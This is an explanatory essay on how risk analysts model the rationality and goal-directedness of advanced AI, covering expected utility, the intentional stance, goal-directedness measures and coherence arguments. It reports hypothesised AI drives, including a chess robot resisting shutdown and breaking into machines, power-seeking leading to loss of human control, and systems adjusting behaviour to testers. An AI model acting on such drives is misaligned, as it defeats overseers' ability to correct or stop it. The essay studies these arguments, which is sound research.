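# How to model the rationality and predictability of advanced AI agents in risk analysis

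## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a rational agent?

In economics, philosophy and computer science, a rational agent is a system that has goals and picks the actions it expects to serve them best. Economists use the idea to model buyers and firms, and AI researchers use it as a design target. People who write about the risks of advanced AI use it to forecast the behavior of machines that do not exist yet, by asking what a machine with a given goal would do if it pursued that goal well. Much of the case for worrying about such machines rests on this reasoning, so it matters whether real systems will resemble rational agents.

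The terms "rational" and "agent" are widely used, but their meanings are not fully settled. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no definition of rationality that serves every purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent in the broad sense is a being with the capacity to act, but philosophers usually use the narrower sense of a being that can act intentionally. For software, it is enough to start with the loose definition in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that agents pursue objectives, guided by models of the world.

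### Expected utility and its limits

The mathematics begins with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that cannot be sure what an action will lead to weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ probability(outcome, given the action) × utility(outcome)

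An expected utility maximiser always picks the option for which this sum is highest.

Take a delivery robot that has to choose between a short road, which sometimes floods, and a long road, which never does. Say a prompt delivery has a utility of 10, a late one 6, and a failed one 0. If the short road is open with probability 0.7, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The long road gives 6 for certain, so the robot takes the short one. If the forecast worsens and the probability falls to 0.5, the short road is worth only 5 and the robot goes the long way round. Its goal is the same in both cases and only its beliefs have changed. An onlooker who knew the utilities and the forecast could have predicted both choices without any idea of how the robot's software works. (The size of the numbers means nothing in itself. Doubling them all, or adding 5 to each, leaves every choice as it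 was.)

A single utility function can represent an agent's choices only if its preferences are coherent, meaning that they satisfy consistency axioms such as having no cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether the agent's values are appropriate. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it is contested. It has trouble with infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, so an agent that departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake.

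A more practical difficulty is that no physical machine can calculate the expected utility of every option in every situation. Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, information and computation allow. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, thought that people "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that meets some aspiration level. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later drew finer distinctions, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi set out. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action. A calculatively rational agent would eventually find the best action, but possibly too late, like a chess program that finds the winning move after its clock has run out. A boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. These limits make irrationality harder to diagnose, because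 a choice that seems foolish may be the best one the system could find with the time and computation it had.

### Good means, good goals and raw ability

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to whatever ends an agent has, so a rational agent need not be a good one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds an influential argument on this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He borrows from Derek Parfit an imaginary person who cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except that they are indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This person would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that such a person could still plan flawlessly. He generalises the point into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on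 what it could ultimately want. In principle, even a superintelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

Carlsmith treats capability and planning as separate properties. A system has "advanced capabilities" if it beats the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, whether or not it makes plans in pursuit of objectives. Software that translates text or classifies proteins may be superb at its job without planning anything. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request has produced a plan, but not necessarily to achieve an objective.

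Bostrom uses "intelligence" differently, to mean roughly instrumental rationality itself, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In this sense, it is nearly true by definition that more intelligent systems are better at choosing means, though Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might fall short in some domains. If intelligence instead means high scores on hard tasks, the same statement is an empirical prediction about the machines people will build, which could be false and does not follow from Bostrom's definition.

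### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging whether a machine is a rational agent by how much that assumption helps an observer predict its behavior. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An observer taking the physical stance traces the electricity through the computer's circuits. An observer taking the design stance reads the program and works out what it will do if nothing breaks. The best chess programs were already too complicated for either method, even for their own designers. An observer could still work out which move would be best and expect the computer to play it, which Dennett calls the intentional stance.

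Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the evidence requires.

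The choice of stance is practical. A chess player can take the intentional stance towards a computer while the person repairing it takes the physical stance, and neither is wrong. Treating the machine as rational is useful when it gives better predictions than the observer can work out from the mechanism. The method is more useful in some cases than in others, although Dennett's willingness to extend it to clams, thermostats and even lightning can make it sound empty. Someone who knows how a thermostat is wired gains nothing by adding that it "believes" the room is warm, but the player facing the chess computer has no other usable method.

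A more serious worry is that the assumption of rationality is hard to refute. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people first revise their guess about what the agent knew or how it weighed its goals, and doubt its rationality only later. An observer with enough freedom to adjust the agent's assumed beliefs and goals can make almost any behaviour look rational after the fact. Therefore, only predictions made before the behaviour is observed should count as evidence for the stance.

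Goal-directedness turns Dennett's idea into a quantity: how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by supposing that it pursues some goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse in a small grid, with cheese to the left or to the right. The hypothesis that the mouse is after cheese predicts its moves well if it goes to whichever side has the cheese, but no better than guessing if it wanders at random. The measure covers every level of competence, so a mouse that often blunders can still count as somewhat goal-directed. By the same reasoning, rationality can also come in degrees.

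Many philosophers think that prediction is the wrong test of whether a system is an agent. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, an action is intentional only if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Most defenders of the theory are realists about those states, meaning they think it is correct to attribute a belief or a desire to a system only if it actually has the right internal representation. Suppose two AI systems behave identically in every test, but one represents an outcome and plans towards it, while training has given the other a separate reflex for each kind of test. A predictive test cannot yet distinguish them, but a realist would call only the planner an agent, and the two could behave differently in a situation that no test had covered. This is a strong point in the realists' favour for risk analysis,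 since people worry most about behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

Examining a model's internals has its own problems, however. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine behavioural measures alongside "mechanistic" ones, in which researchers train a classifier to recognise goal-pursuit in a model's internal activations. Both kinds of measure face a problem of granularity. A mouse's movements can fit equally well with wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A classifier has the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a goal before it can detect one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a formal model fits the system it describes, not an objective property. That conclusion is acceptable for forecasting, which needs a model that fits. Granularity is a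 more serious problem for forecasters, because goals that imply the same actions in every case observed so far can imply quite different actions in the next one.

Carlsmith takes a position in between. The standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, and a system counts as a planner if what it does is similar enough, at some level of abstraction, to justify the same sort of predictions. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose moves, but thermostats and forest fires don't qualify.

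### Where rationality enters the case for AI risk

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the case in a March 2008 conference talk on "The Basic AI Drives", transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't win any more games once it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to resist. Copies of itself and more hardware would help it win, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its goal, would try to improve itself, understand itself and make its goals explicit, become more rational, protect its utility function from change, stay in existence, and acquire space, time, free energy and matter.

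Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to explain why a machine, even one that runs on neural networks, would behave single-mindedly. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a trader could charge for each leg. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences but that together leave it worse off for certain. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, but Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove those it could without giving up too much. He then writes, "Let's now proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational," and his arguments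 that AIs would protect themselves and acquire resources depend on that assumption. A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), derives these drives directly from maximising expected utility.

Bostrom reached the same conclusion from a weaker premise. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Resources are useful for most goals whether or not any agent notices, but agents will pursue them for that reason only if they are rational enough to notice and act accordingly. Bostrom expects this because an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence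 grows.

Bostrom does not think the agent must be fully consistent. He sees the money pump as no strong general reason to remove every incoherent belief, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by keeping a few. Some of the more extreme conclusions still depend on the agent maximising expected utility. A maximiser with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. A satisficer would stop once a count made it confident enough that there were 32.

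Carlsmith asks for less than either, and set out deliberately to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation. The argument of Carlsmith has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that are highly capable, that plan, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
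- It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of those deployed do seek power, with very damaging results.
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

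Carlsmith's planning premise is that the systems use models of the world to make plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out. They need not be expected utility maximisers, have simple or constant objectives, or plan all the time. Rationality matters in the step from having a reason to seek power to actually seeking it. Power helps with most objectives, and Carlsmith argues that a planner that understands this is in a position to recognise the incentive and respond to it. A system could still fail to respond, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI in charge of an electrical grid that wrongly schemes to send all the electricity to one town, yet never considers any plan that involves gaining power. Carlsmith grants that training might produce such systems but doubts that this would be easy, since the planner would have to keep overlooking something it was well placed to see.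 This assumption about how reliably a system connects what it knows with what it is trying to do is much weaker than perfect rationality, but Carlsmith still presents it as an empirical claim that could turn out wrong.

To estimate risk from arguments like these, an analyst has to decide how rational to assume future systems will be. Some may be only partly rational, or erratic, and the analyst has to weigh those possibilities against that of a single-minded planner. The analyst also has to decide how confident to be in these judgments, since the systems do not exist yet and the reasoning may be mistaken.

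## Is rationality a matter of degree, and can the degree be measured?

An analyst who expects future AI systems to be partly rational needs to say how rational, and in what respect. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a starting point in *Group Agency*, their 2011 book on how groups such as companies and states can be agents. They sort standards of rationality into three kinds. Attitude-to-fact standards require an agent's beliefs to match the world. Attitude-to-attitude standards require its beliefs, desires and intentions to fit with one another. Attitude-to-action standards require it to do what its attitudes give it most reason to do.

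The delivery robot described earlier could fall short in any of these ways. It might believe that a flooded road is dry, plan a route over a bridge that it believes is closed, or work out that the long road is better and then take the short one. It might do any of these things rarely or constantly, so an agent can meet each kind of standard more or less well. List and Pettit think that a system must minimally meet the standards to count as an agent at all, but agents can still differ greatly in how far they exceed that minimum.

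All this variation may not fit on a single scale. Konek observes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that a conspiracy theorist and a first-rate forecaster may both have perfectly consistent beliefs, although the forecaster's beliefs are a better guide to action. Anyone giving each of them one overall score would have to decide how much accuracy a given amount of consistency is worth. Even accuracy has no obvious unit, since nobody knows how many true beliefs make up for a false one.

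### Why a thermostat is not a model agent

By a simple count of how often each violates these standards, a working thermostat is more rational than its owner, even though it is a trivial agent, if it is an agent at all. The thermostat violates almost none of them. Its one belief, if it has one, is about the temperature of the room. That belief is true, and the thermostat has no other belief that could contradict it. It also turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than its setting. People hold many false beliefs, contradict themselves and often fail to act on their own best judgement.

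List and Pettit's work suggests a second dimension, the complexity of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Greater complexity creates more opportunities to fail. For example, ten beliefs form 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and a thousand form almost half a million. Complexity also makes it harder for an observer to identify exactly what an agent believes and wants, but it makes explaining the agent's behaviour without referring to beliefs and desires even harder.

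A raw count of inconsistencies is a poor way to compare two systems. A language model that answers questions on many subjects has far more chances to contradict itself than a chess program, and may do so more often even if it is much more sophisticated. A fairer comparison would count inconsistencies as a share of the opportunities for them, or give both systems the same problems.

### Distance from an ideal

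Another way to grade rationality is to describe a perfectly rational agent and measure how far a real one falls short. Philosophers have worked on this mostly for credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. In the standard Bayesian theory, a perfectly rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability and change in a prescribed way when evidence arrives. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. No human fully meets the standard, partly because it requires certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved.

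*Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996) defended ideals that nobody can reach, provided they make sense of one imperfect agent approximating them better than another. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argued that approximating them better also brings benefits, because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Jackson, reviewing the book in *Settling the Unsettled*, explains that Staffel thinks rationality is like learning a language, where every improvement is a gain even if the learner never becomes fluent, and unlike applying for a dream job, where being the second choice brings no benefit.

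Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates how Staffel measures closeness to the ideal. Anna and Bob both know that an event has an objective probability of 0.5, so their credence in it should also be 0.5. Anna's is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.1. Neither meets the requirement, but the squared gap is 0.0001 for Anna and 0.16 for Bob, so Anna is much closer.

When agents have several beliefs, their ranking can depend on the measure. Suppose one agent misses the ideal by 0.1 on each of four credences, while another misses by 0.3 on one and matches the ideal on the other three. The second agent is more rational if we add up the gaps (0.3 against 0.4), but the first is more rational if we count only the largest gap (0.1 against 0.3). Staffel considers four measures, including these two. When rationality involves several requirements, one can either measure the distance to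 the nearest set of credences that meets all of them, or score each requirement separately and combine the scores. According to Jackson, Staffel sees significant advantages in the first approach but does not finally commit to it.

Moving closer to coherence also does not guarantee better decisions. Part of Staffel's case is that more coherent agents are less vulnerable to Dutch books, the gambling counterpart of money pumps. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Konek's counterexample is a man called Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If Joshua moves straight towards them, his guaranteed losses fall to zero, and his credences become more accurate on a standard measure however the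 coin lands.

Joshua now has a choice between two bets. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real chances, the second bet is worth 4.6 on average and the first only 3.8. Joshua picks the second if he goes by his original credence in heads, but he picks the first once that credence rises above one third. The increase makes him harder to exploit but leads him to choose the worse bet. He should have raised his credence in tails to 0.8 and left his credence in heads unchanged.

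Konek thinks Staffel's general strategy can still work if a better measure of practical value replaces vulnerability to Dutch books. But the example weakens any argument that uses exploitability to measure effectiveness, including Omohundro's account of a machine that improves itself by removing its exploitable weaknesses. Removing some of those weaknesses could make the machine less able to achieve its goals.

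Daoust finds a related problem in economics. According to the theory of the second best, when one condition of an ideal cannot be met, satisfying the others may be a mistake. For example, if the delivery robot is firmly convinced that a flooded road is open, it will do better by sometimes failing to act on its beliefs. Making it always act on them, without correcting the false one, would make it fail every time. Daoust shows that the same problem can arise for credences under Staffel's measure. In a worked example with three credences, two relationships hold in the ideal case. When a constraint rules out one of them, the best credences still available break the other too.

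Staffel's theory is a way to grade thinkers from the outside, and Jackson is disappointed that it is not also a guide to how they can improve. Forecasters have a similar problem, because they cannot tell from a system's distance from the ideal which of its faults will disappear first as its developers improve it, and Daoust's result implies that the order matters.

### The Boltzmann rule

Researchers who model behaviour often use a simpler scale with a single number. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, an agent picks better options more often, without always picking the best one:

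P(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) / Σ exp(β × utility of each available action)

The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces utility. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours options with higher utility. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, it becomes an expected utility maximiser.

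In the earlier example, the short road had an expected utility of 7 and the long road 6. A robot with β = 0 takes the short road half the time, one with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 takes it 95 per cent of the time. The rule also makes mistakes rarer when they lose more utility. If the gap between the roads were 4 instead of 1, the robot with β = 1 would take the worse road about 2 per cent of the time.

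The parameter has two limitations. First, its size depends on the units of utility. Doubling every utility makes no difference to a perfect maximiser, but a robot with β fixed at 1 would now take the short road 88 per cent of the time. To describe the original behaviour with the doubled utilities, one has to halve β. Comparing one system's β of 3 with another's β of 1 is therefore meaningless unless both figures use the same scale of utility.

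Second, β describes only random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also make systematic errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. If someone makes the same error every time, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will mistake it for a preference.

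### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule to build the measure of goal-directedness introduced in the previous section. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and they assume that an agent's choices are as random as possible, given how well it does at its goal.

Take their mouse in the grid again, and suppose that it goes to the side with the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation runs as follows, using natural logarithms:

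1. List the variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Propose a goal, in the form of a utility function. Here the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that does that well, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. The Boltzmann rule generates exactly these behaviours as β varies.
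4. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Under the rule, the mouse reaches the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = log 2.
5. Compare this prediction with a coin toss. The average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score.

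A mouse that always reaches the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is 0 and its score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | infinity | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent | log 2 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | −log 2 | 0.19 |
| Never | minus infinity | 0.69 |

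The figure 0.69 also happens to be log 2, but the score and β are different quantities. Doubling the utilities would halve β but leave the score at 0.19, so the score does not depend on the units of utility.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal over pure chance. Suppose the mouse runs 20 times and finds the cheese on 16 of them. The hypothesis that it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time makes this record about 47 times as likely as coin-tossing does. If the mouse had found the cheese every time, the hypothesis that it always heads for the cheese would make the record about a million times as likely as coin-tossing does. Larger problems with more choices allow higher scores because they give an agent more opportunities to show that its success is not due to chance.

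A mouse that never goes to the cheese also scores 0.69. The score makes sense as a measure of evidence rather than of how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, since consistent avoidance is as hard to attribute to chance as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that agents that do worse than chance could be given negative scores, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. A high score can therefore come from a system that pursues the goal its designers intended or from one that avoids it, and the sign of β distinguishes the two.

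The score does not measure rationality either. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent tries to reach a goal in one corner while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When they made more of the agent's moves random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then kept the agent's behaviour optimal but made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for that goal also fell, because many behaviours succeed at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. A perfectly rational agent with an easy goal can therefore score lower than a less rational agent with a difficult one.

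When the goal is unknown, the method can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. In CliffWorld, this score stayed high as the target grew. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the search found a narrower goal than the researchers had set, one that included only those squares.

The class of utility functions needs limits. If a utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing whatever it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. A strongly goal-directed agent can also get a low score if the class leaves out what it is pursuing, so a low score doesn't establish that a system lacks goals.

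One of their theorems makes it easier to search for long-term goals. If an agent's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then the agent must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Testers can therefore find evidence of a long-term plan before it succeeds.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

The mouse calculation takes a goal as given and measures how competently the mouse pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both an agent's goal and its level of rationality from its behaviour alone. They model an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would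 produce that behaviour from that reward function.

A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or have no preference and move the pieces out of habit. Watching more games will not show which is true. The proof applies even to an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that remedy by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They found that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

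- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds at every step.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and fails at every step.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and these explanations contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain more, such as how strong each bias is and why anchoring on an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

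A further rival to the sensible explanation is that the agent has the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the program is only a few symbols longer.

The results about simplicity hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though one could contrive a language in which they fail. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments, such as that people and cultures disagree widely about what is rational. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

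These explanations all predict the same behaviour only while the system stays the same. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time might want cheese and have a β of log 2. It might equally want to avoid cheese and have a β of −log 2, so that it tends to act against its own interests. If its designers made it much more rational, by raising β to a large positive number while keeping its goal the same, it would always go to the cheese on the first hypothesis and never on the second. If instead the mouse wants to do exactly what it already does, it is already perfectly rational and nothing would change. Forecasts about more capable successors to today's systems need this kind of extrapolation, and present behaviour alone cannot support it.

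People nevertheless often judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, people assume that a losing chess player was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that with a few such assumptions built in, data could supply the rest. An AI developer also has evidence that someone observing a human lacks, such as the reward the system received in training. This evidence helps but is not decisive, because the system may have learned a different goal that correlated with the reward during training.

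### Measurement relative to a stated goal

Besides the argument from granularity, Rajcic and Søgaard's case against an objective measure of goal-directedness includes situations where a measure like MacDermott and colleagues' seems to fail. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random and optimal behaviour again look the same. MEG gives a score of zero when an agent's choices cannot affect the outcome. That score is reasonable if read as a statement about evidence, because the mouse's movements provide no evidence of what it wants.

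Their case of two competing mice is harder to analyse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the rival expects the first mouse to do, which depends on what the first mouse expects of the rival, and so on. MEG was designed for a single agent in an environment that does not reason about the agent. Methods that allow for several agents quickly require too much computation, because the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI system that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks its testers are looking for would raise the same difficulty.

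In an experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard, looking inside a system did not reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable signature. The evidence is limited because the networks were very simple and the classifiers saw raw weights instead of the activity inside a working network. They also acknowledge that the type of classifier may partly explain the result.

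They are also open to the reply that goal-directedness may be elusive in theory but useful in practice, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. The reply seems right for risk analysis. MEG compares a stated goal with chance, over stated variables, rather than identifying an agent's one true goal. Anyone who accepts the choice of goal and variables can check the result. For example, we can check whether the cheese hypothesis predicted the mouse's last 20 moves better than a coin toss, even if there is no objective answer to whether the mouse "really" wants cheese.

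The approach works best when the observer names several candidate goals in advance and looks for situations where they imply different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. In a grid where the cheese is the only yellow object, seeking cheese and seeking yellow fit the mouse's behaviour equally well, so the two goals get the same score. A tester could distinguish them by putting white cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. If the mouse keeps going to the block, the goal of seeking yellow will predict its moves. A goal involving cheese will predict them only if the goal is to avoid it.

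## Does growing capability push an AI toward rationality?

Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find and repair their inconsistencies until they behaved much like expected utility maximisers. An analyst who accepted this could assume that future systems will be more rational than present ones without measuring either. Arguments for Omohundro's view usually combine the threat of money pumps with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem from the 1940s.

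### The theorem and the money pump

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
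- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

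An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To derive the delivery robot's utilities, we can set a prompt delivery at 10 and a failed one at 0. By continuity, the robot likes a certain late delivery exactly as much as some gamble between a prompt delivery and a failed one. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of a prompt delivery, a late delivery has a utility of 6.

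The theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates an axiom. Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that it makes no reference to exploitation or loss. Writers on AI risk use money pumps to argue that violating an axiom leaves an agent open to exploitation.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1, and it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The agent accepts both, so it has A again and is $3 poorer. If it started with $30, it will have no money left after ten rounds of these three trades, although it preferred each item it received to the one it gave up.

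### Whether coherence rules anything out

The trader's victim looks foolish only if it cares about the three items and its money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the theorem gives no reason to assume it does. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs Shah's argument before replying to it. Shah's argument relies on the goal of doing whatever one in fact does, the kind of goal that MacDermott and colleagues had to exclude from their measure. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does at each point in the history of the world and 0 to anything else.

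By the same reasoning, the victim of a money pump can count as rational, because it may enjoy the cycle of trades. Grace compares it to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, ending up where they started with less money but having had the trip they wanted. So every behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, and an observer who learns only that a system is a maximiser learns nothing about what it will do. Since some behaviour is harmless, coherence alone does not imply danger.

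Grace accepts the logic but thinks it doesn't address what forecasters need to know, which is how likely different behaviours are. A consideration can change those odds without ruling anything out. Grace also distinguishes behaviour that an outsider could describe as coherent from behaviour that actually fits the agent's preferences.

The main example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, so the assistant is wasting at least $52 a year. If its internal workings contain a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, then the assistant and its makers have a reason to change this, even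 though an outsider could say that it wanted exactly that sequence of deals.

Grace expects such reforms to leave a system similar to its starting point but less conflicted. An agent that is undecided about buying a red ball when it costs between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed price in that range, such as twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases. A fixed price also wastes less. Grace compares the conflicted agent to a company that keeps rotating through three chief executives with different plans and achieves less than it would under any one of them. Pressure toward coherence is therefore probably also pressure toward goal-directed behaviour.

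This reply works against anyone who concludes from Shah's argument that coherence has no bearing on forecasts. However, it relies on the assumption, which the theorem does not support, that AI systems have something like preferences over ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Grace thinks this is likely for systems that have preferences at all, but says the arguments may not apply to a system that merely tends to behave in certain ways.

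### Agents that cannot compare everything

Thornley objects to the money pump itself. An agent with no preference between two things may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it can't rank them. Slightly improving one of the things can show which is the case. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Such a person violates completeness, so no utility function represents their preferences.

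A money pump exists for this case too. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but cannot rank either against the album. It starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Its preferences permit both swaps, but it has lost a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's solution is a rule: never choose an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down.

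| Swap A for B? | Then swap B for A−? | The agent ends up with | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not offered | A | Yes |
| Yes | No | B | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | A− | No, because it turned down A |

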